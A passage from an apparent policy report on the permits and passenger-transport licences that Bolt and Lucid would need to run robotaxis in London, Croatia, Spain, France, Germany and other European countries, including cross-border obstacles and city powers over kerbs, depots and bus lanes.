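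The DVSA cannot grant a permit for a taxi-like service unless every taxi licensing authority in the area consents. In London this is Transport for London (TfL), the body that runs the capital's public transport and main roads. *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the government's guide for local authorities, sets out the process:

- The DVSA asks for consent, and the authority has six weeks to answer yes or no.
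- If the authority does not answer, or refuses without written reasons, the law treats it as having consented.
- If it refuses with reasons, the application ends, and the Act provides no specific right of appeal.

The authority's six-week deadline is short for this industry. Germany, for example, sets no deadline for approving an operating area. But the Act does not say what counts as a good reason for refusal, so an authority that is short of time could refuse and give only brief written reasons. Bolt could ask a court whether the refusal was lawful, but it would probably do better to talk to the authority and apply again. The government encourages companies to hold these talks before they apply, because the authority cannot negotiate once the six weeks begin.

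The VCA assesses how well the Lucid drives, so TfL would not need to. TfL could consider congestion, empty cars circling between rides, kerb space, charging, and whether the service fits the mayor's transport strategy. The DVSA must separately consult the highway authorities and emergency services likely to be substantially affected, but these bodies have no veto.

A service needs consent wherever it carries passengers, even if it only passes through. To take a passenger from Croydon to Gatwick Airport, which is in Crawley, south of London, Bolt would need consent from TfL, Crawley and each Surrey licensing authority along the way. The government does not expect services to cross boundaries during the pilots.

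Consent also gives TfL some control over how fast a fleet grows. If Bolt wanted to change its permit to add cars, the DVSA would have to ask for TfL's consent again. TfL has this control only if the permit states the number of vehicles, because the Act also allows a permit that describes only the kind of vehicle. TfL would do well to ask for a number before it first consents.

### Older and disabled passengers

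The Act does not require robotaxis to be wheelchair accessible. Before granting a permit, the national authority must consider how far the service would improve understanding of what older and disabled passengers need. Every permit must require the company to publish reports on what it does for these passengers.

The Department for Transport also asks applicants to explain how people with limited mobility will get in and out, including in an emergency, and how the service will accommodate assistance dogs. A new advisory panel will recommend further measures. These arrangements may be enough for a pilot of a few dozen cars but would be weak for a large fleet, because a company could comply by reporting that wheelchair users cannot ride. Every London black cab has to take a wheelchair, but a Midsize saloon or small SUV will not without a major redesign.

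### Whether anyone has a permit

Popa (2026) reported in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that no operator had completed even the first stage of the permit process in London by 4 September 2026. Uber and the British developer Wayve had started selling rides the day before, but under ordinary private-hire licences. Each car had a licensed driver who was legally responsible for the whole journey. EconoTimes reported that this was still the case at the start of November.

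Bolt already runs a private-hire business in London, so it could use a Lucid there. That would show riders and Transport for London what the car can do, but Bolt would still be paying a driver.

### Lucid and Bolt on each route

| Step | Pilot scheme | Full regime | Likely applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car | VCA approval | VCA approval, perhaps under adapted rules | Lucid |
| The ADS | Special order and listing | Authorisation, with a self-driving entity | Lucid, with evidence from Nvidia |
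| Running it with nobody in charge | Conditions in the special order | Operator licence | Bolt |
| Carrying passengers | APS permit, or possibly a taxi or private-hire licence | APS permit | Bolt |

The pilot scheme may end before Lucid can use it, because the first Midsize and the full regime are both due in the second half of 2027. If both arrive on schedule, Lucid would do best to prepare for the full regime. If the full regime is delayed but the Midsize is on time, Bolt could begin with a small fleet under the pilot scheme. Bolt could also apply sooner with another manufacturer's car, which would give its staff experience of working with the DVSA and TfL.

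The software would need considerable work for Britain whichever route the companies took. Bolt and Nvidia will gather their first data in Madrid, where traffic drives on the right. Much of what Alpamayo learns there about pedestrians and braking should carry over, but it will need new evidence for roundabouts, turns across oncoming traffic and bus lanes on the left. The VCA may also require notice before Nvidia makes significant changes to the code.

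The choice of self-driving entity is more open than the choice of applicant in the EU, where the manufacturer is responsible for the system. The government expects the entity to be either the ADS developer or the carmaker. Nvidia is a strong candidate because it controls the code and can correct it, but it supplies many carmakers and may not want to be liable for every fleet that uses Alpamayo.

Lucid would have to show that it is financially sound, but its available funds run out in the fourth quarter of 2027, around the time the first authorisations could be granted. It is still the more likely company to take responsibility for the car in Great Britain, since it will probably have already done so in the EU. Bolt would also have to show that it is financially sound, as both operator and permit holder.

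### Who should decide in London

The government sees the permits as a way to attract investment before the full regime begins. In his foreword to the consultation response, the roads minister, Simon Lightwood, called safety the "highest priority" and predicted new jobs and more independence for disabled people. In the University of Warwick's *Expert comment on the Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy there, welcomed the regulations as a clear legal route to commercial services.

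Members of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, are much less confident. In October, the Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found considerable uncertainty about many of the claimed benefits. Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the operators' safety claims. The committee was also unconvinced that results from US cities would hold on London's more complex roads, and it heard reports of cars hesitating, making unexpected manoeuvres and dealing poorly with emergency services.

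The committee reported that the cars on trial in London could not take wheelchairs and would have no driver to help passengers get in. The government's promise of more independence may well come true for blind passengers who can walk to the car, but people who cannot leave their wheelchairs will benefit only if companies choose to buy different vehicles.

Private-hire drivers told the committee that they were desperately worried for their livelihoods, and the committee wants TfL to seek funding for a fair transition. This could be awkward for Bolt, which would be asking TfL to let it replace some of the drivers who now work through its app.

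TfL has promised guidance on how it will decide on consent but had given no date by October. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, blamed the wider delay on infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, wants more powers over robotaxis. The Assembly committee wants TfL to issue and withdraw the permits itself and to limit the size of fleets.

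Supporters of national permits argue that companies face one set of standards, without the differences between authorities that German applicants complain about. London argues that TfL already licenses the city's taxis and is responsible for keeping its buses moving, so it will have to deal with the consequences if thousands of extra cars arrive. TfL can already refuse a service, but once it has consented, it cannot suspend the permit or add a condition. Even if the cars block a bus route every evening, it can only make its case to the DVSA.

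A sensible compromise would leave vehicle safety to the VCA and let TfL limit fleet size and kerb use, with published reasons and a right of appeal. Bolt would lose some freedom to expand, but it could plan for a known limit more easily than for a veto with no published criteria.

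## Permission to operate in Croatia, Spain, Luxembourg, France and other countries

Bolt cannot reach its target in one or two welcoming countries. In Highways News' *European driverless car sector has “fallen behind” US and China*, Bolt's chief executive, Markus Villig, accepted that a company could test driverless cars, and perhaps run them, in the Baltic or Nordic countries, but said that market was too small to make business sense. "We need big cities," he said. Europe's big cities are spread across many countries, whose rules differ on who approves the streets, whether someone must sit in the car and who pays when it runs a red light.

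### Croatia

Croatian law allows driverless cars on the road with nobody inside to supervise them. For some years, the traffic law had exempted fully automated cars from the rule that a driver must sit in the driver's seat, but had almost no other rules for them. In November 2024 the government sent parliament a bill to fill the gap, Vlada Republike Hrvatske's *Konačni prijedlog zakona o izmjenama i dopunama Zakona o sigurnosti prometa* (2024). It evidently passed within weeks, because Narodne novine's *Pravilnik o dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim pregledima vozila na cesti* (2025), published in the official gazette on 10 January 2025, cites a late-2024 amendment to the traffic law.

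Under the bill, a car may drive itself only within an area approved for it. According to the explanatory notes, the body that manages the roads gives that approval, at least for tests. To go beyond tests, the owner also needs the transport ministry's consent, which is available only to a company whose car is registered in Croatia and meant for public transport. The bill does not limit the size of the area or the number of cars.

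An operator must be available to help, either in the car or remotely. As under the EU's rules, the operator can confirm a manoeuvre or tell the car to stop but does not drive it. Operators need a driving licence and Croatia's professional driver's certificate, and they must work from within Croatia, so Bolt could not oversee its Zagreb cars from a control room in Tallinn or Berlin.

That rule is more expensive than it seems because small control rooms are inefficient. Suppose Bolt has 100 cars in Zagreb, each needs help every four hours on average, and a typical call takes three minutes. An average of 1.25 calls would then be in progress at any moment. If calls arrive at random and fewer than one in 20 may wait for a free operator, a standard queueing formula shows that Bolt would need four operators on duty, or one for every 25 cars. A shared control room for 1,000 cars in ten countries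 would need 20, or one for every 50 cars, while ten separate rooms would need 40. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, so the separate rooms would need roughly 100 more people.

The Croatian government's bill makes the owner of a driverless car liable for traffic offences, unless someone tampered with the car or the owner can name another person who was at fault. Bolt wants to own its fleet, so it would have to pay these fines itself. A company that lets a car leave its approved area faces a fine of €10,000 to €132,000, and after a repeat offence the authorities also impound the car temporarily. Anyone who deliberately forces a driverless car into an unnecessary emergency stop faces a fine of €1,000 to €5,000.

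Croatia's interior ministry must temporarily ban a type of driverless car after an incident that seriously endangers safety and happens without an operator's intervention. The ban lasts until the fault is fixed. The owner can challenge it in court but has no ordinary appeal. Because the ban covers the whole type, a crash involving another company's Lucid in Split could take Bolt's Lucids off the road in Zagreb.

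Croatia requires much less of the operator than Germany does, with no daily inspection by a master mechanic and no engineer in the control room. It relies heavily on the EU's approval of the car, although a draft ordinance, e-Savjetovanja's *Pravilnik o izmjenama i dopunama Pravilnika o tehničkim uvjetima vozila u prometu*, would add technical conditions, such as choosing lanes and speeds that let the car finish its trip safely. The short rulebook has probably helped Croatia attract companies. It also leaves much to the judgement of whoever approves the area.

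Companies can charge fares in Croatia, and Zagreb has had a commercial robotaxi service since April 2026. The government prepared a parallel change to the Road Transport Act to cover automated passenger transport as a business, and the Croatian parliament considered it in the same session (Hrvatski sabor, 2024).

### Spain's testing programme

In Spain, the national government decides whether driverless cars may operate. An agreement with the city of Valencia, published in the official gazette (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2026), restates that the constitution gives the state exclusive power over motor traffic. The interior ministry exercises that power through its traffic authority, the DGT. The Madrid region, whose support Bolt has praised, can help with roads and local contacts but cannot authorise a driverless car.

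The DGT authorises tests under a programme called ES-AV, which it set up by an instruction in 2025. The programme has three phases, and the applicant must justify the phase it chooses. The authority's list of documents, DGT's *Guía de documentación para solicitudes de pruebas en Programa ES-AV*, gives three ways to show that the car is fit to test:

- an independent assessment, for example by a test centre that the DGT has designated
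- a test authorisation for the same kind of car and technology from another country in the European Economic Area, with the file that supported it
- a special route that combines real safety data, possibly from outside Europe, with an assessment of the car, which in exceptional cases can be the applicant's own declaration

The third route could suit Nvidia, which has American data. Bolt's pilot in Luxembourg would help little with the second, because it uses a Stellantis vehicle with software from the Chinese developer Pony.ai. A permit for that combination would give the DGT little information about a Lucid running Alpamayo.

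Whichever route it takes, Bolt must identify every car by its chassis number, name the software version and describe how it controls later versions. It must list the people who will operate the cars, each of whom must have held a licence for at least two years. It must also supply a digital map of the test area, a safety plan and proof of insurance, and declare that the cars match the technical configuration that was assessed. If Bolt starts in 2027 with an older Lucid and later changes to the Midsize, it should expect to submit much of the file again.

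The test plan may include a stage with members of the public on board, but this does not establish whether the company can charge them. The guide also refers to people who can drive, handle or control the car, which may allow an operator to be outside it. The first robotaxi permit under ES-AV is more restrictive than the guide.

### What the September permit allows

On 10 September 2026, a week before Lucid and Bolt announced their plan, the Chinese developer WeRide, Uber and the fleet operator AVOMO said they had received Spain's first national permit for Level 4 passenger cars. The permit lets them map streets, check routes and test whether the service is ready, according to TNW's *Spain gives WeRide and Uber its first permit for Level 4*. The first phase has 20 cars in busy parts of Greater Madrid, each with a specialist on board supervising.

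The permit covers a Level 4 system, but the companies cannot send empty cars to customers during this first phase. They hoped to start commercial rides by the end of 2026, after meeting further operational and regulatory milestones. The first phase has 20 cars, and TNW does not indicate that the permit caps the later fleet.

The permit also gives Bolt no rights, because it covers WeRide's GXR, a different vehicle with different software, and belongs to a group that includes Bolt's largest rival. Bolt does gain a precedent, because the DGT has now processed one robotaxi application and will know better what to ask for in the next.

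Spain's permits allow somewhat less than its public statements suggest. In October 2025, the cover of the traffic authority DGT's magazine, *Tráfico y Seguridad Vial* (2025), announced that everything was ready for travelling without a driver. Eleven months later, every car in the first robotaxi fleet still needed a person inside. A regular service needs permanent rules on who counts as the driver and who is responsible for offences. Spain has worked on these since at least December 2024, the date of a text to amend its general traffic and vehicle regulations, *Modificacion Reglamento General Circulacion y Reglamento General Vehiculos conduccion automatizada* (2024).

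### France

France, one of Bolt's next two countries after Spain, adopted permanent rules in 2021 that took effect in September 2022. They allow automated transport services on routes or in zones fixed in advance, but not private cars that drive their owners anywhere. A robotaxi service limited to part of Paris could therefore qualify. It would not need a safety driver, but trained staff would have to be able to intervene remotely.

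In France the organiser of the service makes the final decision to open it, whereas in Germany a state authority approves the operating area. Before opening the service, the French procedure requires the organiser to build a safety case in stages, first for the technical system and then for the particular route or zone, and to obtain a favourable opinion from an independent assessor accredited by the state. For a commercial robotaxi fleet, the organiser would probably be Bolt.

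Using an accredited assessor could be quicker than waiting for an official to sign a permit, because Bolt could hire one early and work through problems as they came up. But Bolt would be paying the assessor that judges it. An assessor that approved poor safety cases could lose its accreditation, which limits this danger, but the public would still have to trust a report that Bolt commissioned. The national rules set no maximum fleet size, so the main limit is the zone where the robotaxis may operate.

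France also assigns responsibility differently from Croatia. If a car injures someone while the ADS is driving, French criminal law can hold the manufacturer responsible where it was at fault. Lucid could therefore face prosecution if one of its cars hit a cyclist in Lyon, whereas Bolt would be fined if one ran a red light in Zagreb. The two companies will need contracts that work under both systems.

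In France, Bolt would first need authorisation from the transport ministry to test. Since 2019, the law has allowed the person responsible for a test car to be outside it. Selling rides is a separate matter, because the rules for taxis and private-hire cars are written for licensed human drivers.

### Luxembourg

Bolt's robotaxi plans are furthest along in Luxembourg, though not with Lucid. China Daily's *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Pony.ai was close to starting a trial there with Bolt and Stellantis. Villig welcomed the country's "progressive approach to testing", and Pony.ai's chief executive, Peng Jun, also spoke of testing and validation, but neither described a paid driverless service.

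Luxembourg's Ministry of Mobility and Public Works authorises trials of automated vehicles. It decides which roads they may use, how many cars may run and whether a safety driver must be on board. An authorisation for Pony.ai's system would not cover a Lucid, so Bolt would have to apply again, although it would already know the officials.

After EU transport ministers met in Dublin in September, Luxembourg's minister, Yuriko Backes, said that automated cars could improve road safety but that countries must not rely on them alone, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Calls for Coordinated Approach to Automated Driving at EU Meeting* (2026). Backes also wanted a coordinated approach across borders. This matters to Luxembourg because nearly half of its workforce commutes from France, Germany and Belgium, and a robotaxi that had to turn back at the border would be useless for many of those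 journeys.

### Other countries

Several other countries began with laws for trials. Switzerland has gone further and has rules for regular driverless traffic on approved routes.

| Country | Rules and the year they began | Who decides | Where the responsible person may be | Signed the 2026 testbed declaration? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Act on experiments with self-driving cars, 2019 | Transport minister | Outside the car | Yes, in June |
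| Norway | Act on testing self-driving vehicles, 2018 | Public Roads Administration | Depends on the permit | Yes, in September |
| Sweden | Ordinance on trials with automated vehicles, 2017 | Transport Agency | In or outside the car | Yes, in June |
| Switzerland | Ordinance on automated driving, 2025 | The canton, for each route | In a control centre | No |
| Estonia | Trials on public roads, 2017 | Transport Administration | In or outside the car | Yes, in June |

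Even a robotaxi that the Dutch RDW had certified for the whole EU would need separate permission to run without a driver in Amsterdam.

Switzerland is outside the EU, but its system resembles Germany's, with the cantons in the role of the German states. A service in Basel would need the canton to approve its routes, and it would need two further permissions to serve the suburbs across the French and German borders.

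Xinhua's *Portugal to join EU cross-border autonomous vehicle testing network* (2026) reports that Portugal's law allowing tests on public roads took effect earlier in 2026, and that several companies have already asked the transport institute for preliminary meetings.

### One car from Zagreb to Ljubljana

Suppose Bolt has a fully approved fleet in Zagreb and a rider orders a Lucid to Ljubljana, Slovenia, about 140 kilometres away and mostly by motorway. Both countries are in the Schengen area, so a human taxi driver would normally cross the border with little or no delay.

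The car's EU type-approval is valid in Slovenia, so officials there could not demand a new crash test or refuse the car over its brakes. But if the ADS certificate lists only Croatia, Lucid must have it amended before the car can operate as a robotaxi in Slovenia.

The next obstacle is at the edge of the approved area in Zagreb, well before the border. To drive beyond it, Bolt needs the agreement of the motorway's manager and the Croatian transport ministry. Bolt is eligible to apply because its car is registered in Croatia and carries the public.

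The Croatian permission ends at the border because Croatia cannot suspend Slovenian traffic law. The Vienna Convention's exception for driverless cars does not carry over the border either. Slovenia would have to decide whether the car may drive itself on the motorway, who is responsible for its offences, and whether to accept an operator in Zagreb. Slovenian police would also need a way to reach that operator and check that they are qualified.

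Without permission to operate in Slovenia, the Lucid has to stop before the border. If it is a dual-mode vehicle, a Bolt employee can get in at the last service area, switch the stationary car to manual mode and drive the rest of the way. The rider reaches Ljubljana, but Bolt has to pay for a driver and get the car back. If the car had no steering wheel, the rider would have to change to another vehicle.

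If Bolt also had a fleet in Ljubljana, different rules would apply to trips from Slovenia into Croatia than to trips the other way. A Slovenian-registered Lucid could not get the ministry's consent to drive outside an approved area in Croatia, because the Vlada Republike Hrvatske bill reserves that consent for cars registered in Croatia. Two countries' rules can therefore be incompatible even when both are willing to allow robotaxis.

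The distinction makes some sense. A car brakes about as well in Zagreb as in Ljubljana, but whether it can handle a particular tunnel, whether rescue crews can reach it and whether its operator answers the phone in Slovenian depend on the place and the company. However, much of the file does not depend on place, including staff training, cybersecurity and how the control room handles emergencies. Bolt will have to submit that material again in every country because EU law does not require one authority to accept another's review.

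Most taxi rides don't go near a border, so the stop at the service area would matter little to Bolt outside places such as Luxembourg, Basel or Strasbourg. The repeated applications are a much bigger problem for a plan for 25,000 cars.

### The declaration on cross-border tests

On 8 June 2026, EU transport ministers signed a declaration of intent to create large cross-border test areas. Euronews (2026) counted 17 countries, a number many outlets repeated, but the European Commission's *EU Ministers back cross-border initiative for autonomous vehicle testbeds* (2026) lists 18, including Lithuania. Spain joined in September, and Portugal, Slovakia and Norway followed on 29 September, bringing the total to 22, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ramps up autonomous vehicle trials with new multi-country partnership* (2026).

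The declaration authorises neither commercial services nor tests. A company still needs a permit from each country where it wants to drive. Xinhua fairly described the aim as a zone in which cars could cross borders without a separate authorisation in each state, but the official note to ministers, the Council of the European Union's *EU Large-Scale Cross-Border Testbed initiative for autonomous vehicles* (2026), is more guarded. One group of officials will look for common principles and minimum criteria, and "will strive for mutual recognition of approvals". A second group will coordinate projects, mainly in public transport, freight and logistics.

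Robotaxis are not among the uses highlighted in the note, although a paid city service might count as public transport if local authorities were involved. The initial funding is €20 million for digital infrastructure, or less than €1 million per signatory.

A trip from Luxembourg to Trier, just over the German border, is probably the best early test of whether the declaration changes anything. Both countries signed it and already run joint test field activities with France, as electrive's *17 EU member states eye ‘cross-border’ autonomous driving tests* (2026) reports. Their officials have worked together for years, so if they cannot agree on a single application for a handful of test cars, other pairs of countries are unlikely to do better. Even a successful scheme would not help the Zagreb car, because Slovenia has not signed the declaration.

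European countries have made similar promises before. The 2016 Declaration of Amsterdam was meant to prevent a patchwork of national rules, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *What is the Declaration of Amsterdam on self-driving and connected vehicles*. A year later, 29 countries signed a letter of intent on cross-border tests, and the Commission spoke of avoiding "having vehicles stopped when they reach a border", as Pinsent Masons (2017) reported. The 29 included Slovenia and all 22 signatories of the 2026 declaration.

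The new initiative has better prospects in one respect, because several companies now want to run fleets in more than one country and will complain if nothing changes. In 2017 hardly anyone had a driverless car to take across a border, and officials had no concrete application to discuss.

### The call for common rules

Some governments want to go beyond tests. At the Dublin meeting, Estonia's infrastructure minister, Kuldar Leis, argued that fragmented rules were holding back self-driving cars and that rules for their use should be as uniform as possible across Europe, according to Logistikauudised's *Taristuminister* (2026). Estonia has a clear interest in the matter because it is Bolt's home country. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Slovakia had already written to the Commission in June, blaming differences in national ride-hailing rules in particular.

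24 Orë's *Shtatë vende të BE-së kërkojnë rregulla të përbashkëta për automjetet autonome* (2026) reports that a larger group, made up of Estonia, Austria, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain, asked the European Commission around 1 December for harmonised rules on autonomous vehicles. Spain's support is the most useful to Bolt because Madrid is its first city and Spain gives the group a large member state. Oddly, Latvia wants common rules but has not signed the testbed declaration.

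The call does not change the law. The Commission would have to propose legislation, and the European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on it. Agreement in the Council normally requires the same majority as a TCMV vote, and the seven countries have only about a fifth of the EU's population. Germany and France are not among them, and both already have national systems that their officials and companies have spent years learning.

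A single EU operating permission would save Bolt the most work but is the least likely outcome, because it would take decisions about local streets and policing away from the authorities that deal with the results. Countries could more easily agree to accept each other's reviews of matters that do not depend on location. Spain's ES-AV programme already does something similar for tests by accepting another country's authorisation as technical evidence.

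If other countries did the same for regular service, Bolt could prove once that its control room worked and that its staff knew what to do in a fire. It would then apply in each new country only for permission to use the streets. Governments could agree to this without waiting for an EU law, and the working group on the testbeds would be well suited to draft the agreement. The governments would have to drop some national requirements, starting with rules like Croatia's that require remote staff to work inside the country.

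## Passenger-transport licences and city permits

Even if a Lucid may legally drive itself around Munich, it cannot carry paying passengers until Bolt has a passenger-transport licence. In Great Britain, an APS permit, granted with local consent, covers this requirement, but in the EU Bolt must follow each country's rules, which were written for taxi drivers and chauffeurs.

### Why a fare needs its own licence

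Lawmakers use taxi law for safety, but also to keep fares predictable and to stop newcomers from taking the busiest routes while buses serve the rest. These last two aims apply whether or not a car has a human driver, so permission for a car to drive itself does not address them.

Germany's Passenger Transport Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Personenbeförderungsgesetz*, 1961), which parliament overhauled in 2021, generally requires a licence for anyone who carries people by car for payment or as a business. Free rides are exempt, but "payment" includes indirect commercial benefits, so an authority could treat free rides that promoted Bolt's app as paid. Bolt should clarify this before offering such rides.

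Another exemption covers rides that cost no more per kilometre than a federal mileage allowance, which has long been 30 cents. It suits people who share a car to work, though businesses may use it too. A robotaxi that carried riders for 150 km a day could earn at most €45 under it. Remote supervision, with one person for every 20 cars, would cost €41 per car per day, so nobody could run a fleet on the exemption.

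The passenger-transport licence should add few safety requirements. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), the duties of the keeper and the technical supervisor probably already cover most of what the licence requires of a driverless service. Bolt would still need a registered office or branch in Germany, and a manager who had worked in the trade or passed an exam.

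### Why Bolt's present business is not enough

Bolt's app mostly matches riders with licensed drivers or partner companies that supply the cars. In Spain, for example, Bolt works with private-hire fleet owners, as *Top EU court rejects Barcelona's ride-hailing restrictions* reported in 2023. German law treats a platform that only arranges rides as an intermediary, which does not need a licence.

Bolt would lose that status if it owned and ran a fleet. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explained in a paper on the 2021 reform that, under settled German case law, the carrier is whoever acts as the rider's contractual partner, even if it pays a licensed firm to do the driving. If Bolt sold the ride and also supplied the car, it would clearly be the carrier.

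If Bolt instead leased the Lucids to its partners, the partner holding the licence would have to run the service in its own name, at its own risk and for its own account, so it would have to take the profit or loss. The partner would probably also become the cars' keeper, responsible for daily checks and remote supervision. If Bolt set the fares, ran the control room and kept the takings, the partner would be the operator in name only, and the Act disregards arrangements that serve to evade the duties it imposes.

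### Four German categories

The Act has no category for robotaxis, but a service could fit one of four existing ones.

| Category | How people ride | Fares | Limits on numbers | After a ride |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | They hail it, find it at a rank or book it | The authority sets them | The authority must refuse licences that would threaten the local taxi trade | It may wait at a rank |
| Hire car | They book the whole car | The company sets them, but the authority can impose a minimum | No fixed limit | It must return to base unless it has a new order |
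| Pooled on-demand service | They book and may share with strangers | The company sets them, above any minimum | The authority can refuse a service that harms public transport | In principle it need not return |
| On-demand public transport | They book within a fixed area and fixed hours | The authority approves them, as for buses | The authority can refuse if existing services meet the need | It need not return |

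Taxis pay 7% VAT on their fares, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, while hire cars generally pay 19%. After VAT, a taxi company keeps €18.69 of a €20 fare and a hire-car company keeps €16.81. But a taxi company must charge exactly the official fare, which would rule out Bolt's usual practice of raising prices when demand is high. It must also carry anyone who asks for a ride within its area.

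The hire-car category is closest to what Bolt's German partners do now. Its major drawback is the return-to-base duty. According to a notice from the city of Bielefeld, the car must return straight to base after each ride unless another order came in before or during the trip. The company also may not sell single seats.

Suppose 500 robotaxis each complete 25 rides a day and one ride in five ends with no new order. If the base is 8 km away, the fleet drives 20,000 km a day returning to it, or 40 km per car. The duty to return would hardly matter in the evening rush, because a new order would nearly always arrive in time. It would cost Bolt most on quiet nights, when fares are scarce. Several small bases would shorten the trips but increase rent.

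Parliament created the two on-demand categories in 2021. According to the bill published by the Deutscher Bundestag, authorities had been fitting new app-based services into the old categories in different ways, which left operators unsure where they stood. The pooled category seems to suit robotaxis because it carries no duty to operate and in principle no duty to return. But Bolt would have to give up the private ride that most of its customers order today, since riders must accept detours for strangers, and local authorities would have more say over the service.

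Running the robotaxis as on-demand public transport would make Bolt part of the bus network. A company that wants to run such a service without a public contract must normally apply a year in advance, and the authority must refuse if the company would pick individual profitable routes out of an existing network. This approach could work well for a few dozen Lucids that take people home from suburban stations, especially if the transit operator paid for them, but it is unlikely to suit thousands of cars.

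### Who grants the German licence

For taxis, hire cars and pooled services, the company applies to the authority where it has its office or branch. Bolt could in theory base its Munich cars in a neighbouring district with a friendlier authority, but hire cars would then have to drive back there after their rides. A public-transport service needs a licence from the authority for the area it serves. The licensing authority may not be the one that approves the operating area, so a city could have two case files on the same cars.

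The licence for any of the first three categories lists each car's number plate. If Bolt has 500 cars and replaces each after five years, it will have to update the list for about 100 cars a year. That is tedious but manageable, and a sensible authority would accept the changes in batches.

The Act also lets an authority license a service that does not fully match any category under the one that fits best. To test a new kind of transport, the authority can grant exceptions from the Act for up to five years, provided that they do not conflict with the public interest in transport. Bolt could apply for such an exception to run hire cars without the return duty. If its fleet had grown to 2,000 cars by the fifth year, Bolt would then need either a change in the law or enough parking spaces to comply with the return duty.

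### Spain and the ratio of one to thirty

Spain has tried to limit private-hire cars directly. The car needs its own licence, the rider must book in advance, and the driver may not cruise for customers. For years the law also let authorities refuse new licences once there was more than one private-hire car for every 30 taxis. Parliament dropped this ratio in 2009, and the number of private-hire cars rose sharply. The ratio was later restored.

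In 2018 Barcelona's metropolitan authority required a second licence, on top of the national one, for private-hire trips within the metropolitan area. It capped these licences at one-thirtieth of the number of taxis. Fifteen private-hire companies, including Prestige and Limousine, challenged the rules, and the Catalan high court asked the Court of Justice of the EU whether they broke EU law. The Court ruled in June 2023 in *Prestige and Limousine* (case C-50/21).

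The judges treated both measures as restrictions on the freedom of establishment, the right of a company from one member state to set up in another. A city can justify such a restriction only if it serves a serious public interest and goes no further than necessary. Managing traffic and protecting the environment qualify as such interests, but keeping taxis profitable does not, even though Spanish law calls taxis a service of general interest.

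The ratio failed that test. Barcelona offered no evidence that the ratio reduced congestion or pollution, and the Spanish government told the court it knew of no study on the subject. The judges suggested milder measures, such as limits at certain hours, traffic restrictions in certain areas and emission standards. They left the final check to the Catalan court.

The second licence remains lawful if its criteria are objective, non-discriminatory and known in advance, and if the city does not repeat checks that another procedure has already covered. The last condition could help Bolt, which would have a strong case against a city that made its licence depend on new braking tests for a car that already had EU approval. The city's legal position would be much stronger if it asked where 500 cars would wait between rides.

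Taxi drivers in Barcelona celebrated the ruling because cities could still restrict private-hire cars under certain conditions, Catalan News' *European Courts overturn limits on ride-hailing services such as Uber and Cabify* (2023) reported. Fleet owners also found something to like in it, and their spokesman expected regulators to base the number of cars on passengers' needs from then on. Within weeks, the Spanish government rewrote its rules so that authorities could refuse licences on traffic and environmental grounds.

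The judgment still allows some caps. A city might well defend one if it had good data showing that another 500 cars would slow its buses. Robotaxi logs could make this easier, because they record every kilometre driven empty. An emissions argument for a cap would be weaker, because the Lucids are electric.

### Licences for a fleet of 500

The metropolitan authority told the court that it had granted 10,523 taxi licences. The old ratio of one private-hire licence for every 30 taxi licences would therefore have allowed 350 private-hire vehicles. A fleet of 500 private-hire robotaxis would have required 15,000 taxi licences, so Bolt could not have run a fleet that size in Barcelona even if it had held every private-hire licence in the conurbation.

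If the ratio did not apply but the second licence was still required, Bolt would need 500 national and 500 metropolitan licences for 500 cars. To keep 500 cars on the road while a tenth of the fleet was charging or under repair, it would have to own 556 cars and hold 1,112 licences. If the authority issued no new national licences and Bolt had to buy existing ones for, say, €50,000 each, the national licences alone would cost €27.8 million.

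The ratio looks even less compatible with the plan at a larger scale, because cities that applied it would need 750,000 taxis between them before they could license 25,000 private-hire robotaxis.

Madrid, where Bolt wants to start, is a more promising market than Barcelona. A 2018 decree gave the regions control over private-hire trips within cities, and in 2022 the Madrid region passed a law that lets existing licence holders keep offering them. However, the Spanish licence is for hiring out vehicles *with a driver*. Unless lawmakers or the region say otherwise, an official could reasonably refuse it to a driverless car, regardless of what the national traffic authority has allowed.

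### France

French private-hire law also assumes a driver. It calls the service *voiture de transport avec chauffeur*, and each chauffeur must hold a professional card. Otherwise the law is fairly open. Companies join a national register, which has no limit on the number of cars, and set their own fares. Riders must book in advance, and after a ride, a car with no further booking must return to base or to a parking place off the street. Taxis may pick people up on the street, but local authorities limit their numbers. Once France had decided what should replace the chauffeur's card, a private-hire fleet of 500 would need one company registration and would not have to buy scarce licences.

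### What a city controls without a licence

Even where a region or ministry grants the licences, Bolt still needs a lot from the city, including kerb space. If 500 cars make 12,500 trips a day, they stop 25,000 times to pick up or drop off passengers. If a tenth of those stops fall in the busiest hour and each lasts a minute, about 42 cars are standing at the kerb on average during that hour.

Depots are just as important. A car that drives 300 km a day and uses 18 kWh per 100 km needs 54 kWh a day. Charging 500 of these cars in six hours at night takes 4.5 megawatts, so the depot needs a large site and a strong grid connection. The city may own suitable land, but the grid company decides when to connect the chargers.

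Powers differ by country, but in most places the division looks roughly like this:

| Matter | What the city can refuse | What it has to negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping places | Reserved bays, or stops where the rules forbid them | That the cars avoid legal but awkward places, such as a school gate at eight in the morning |
| Depots and charging | A lease on city land, or planning permission if there are planning grounds | When cars leave a depot that already has permission |
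| Bus lanes | Access, where the city sets the traffic rules | That the cars avoid a street where they delay buses |
| Restricted zones | Entry, under rules that treat comparable cars alike | Fewer cars in the centre on a busy evening |
| Emergency services | Entry to a street that police or firefighters have closed | A direct telephone line, training for crews, and digital warnings of closures |

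The type of licence affects where a robotaxi can drive and wait. At the time of the Barcelona case, Spanish taxis could use bus lanes and wait at stops on the public road, but private-hire cars could not. Under those rules, a robotaxi with a private-hire licence would have to use the general traffic lanes.

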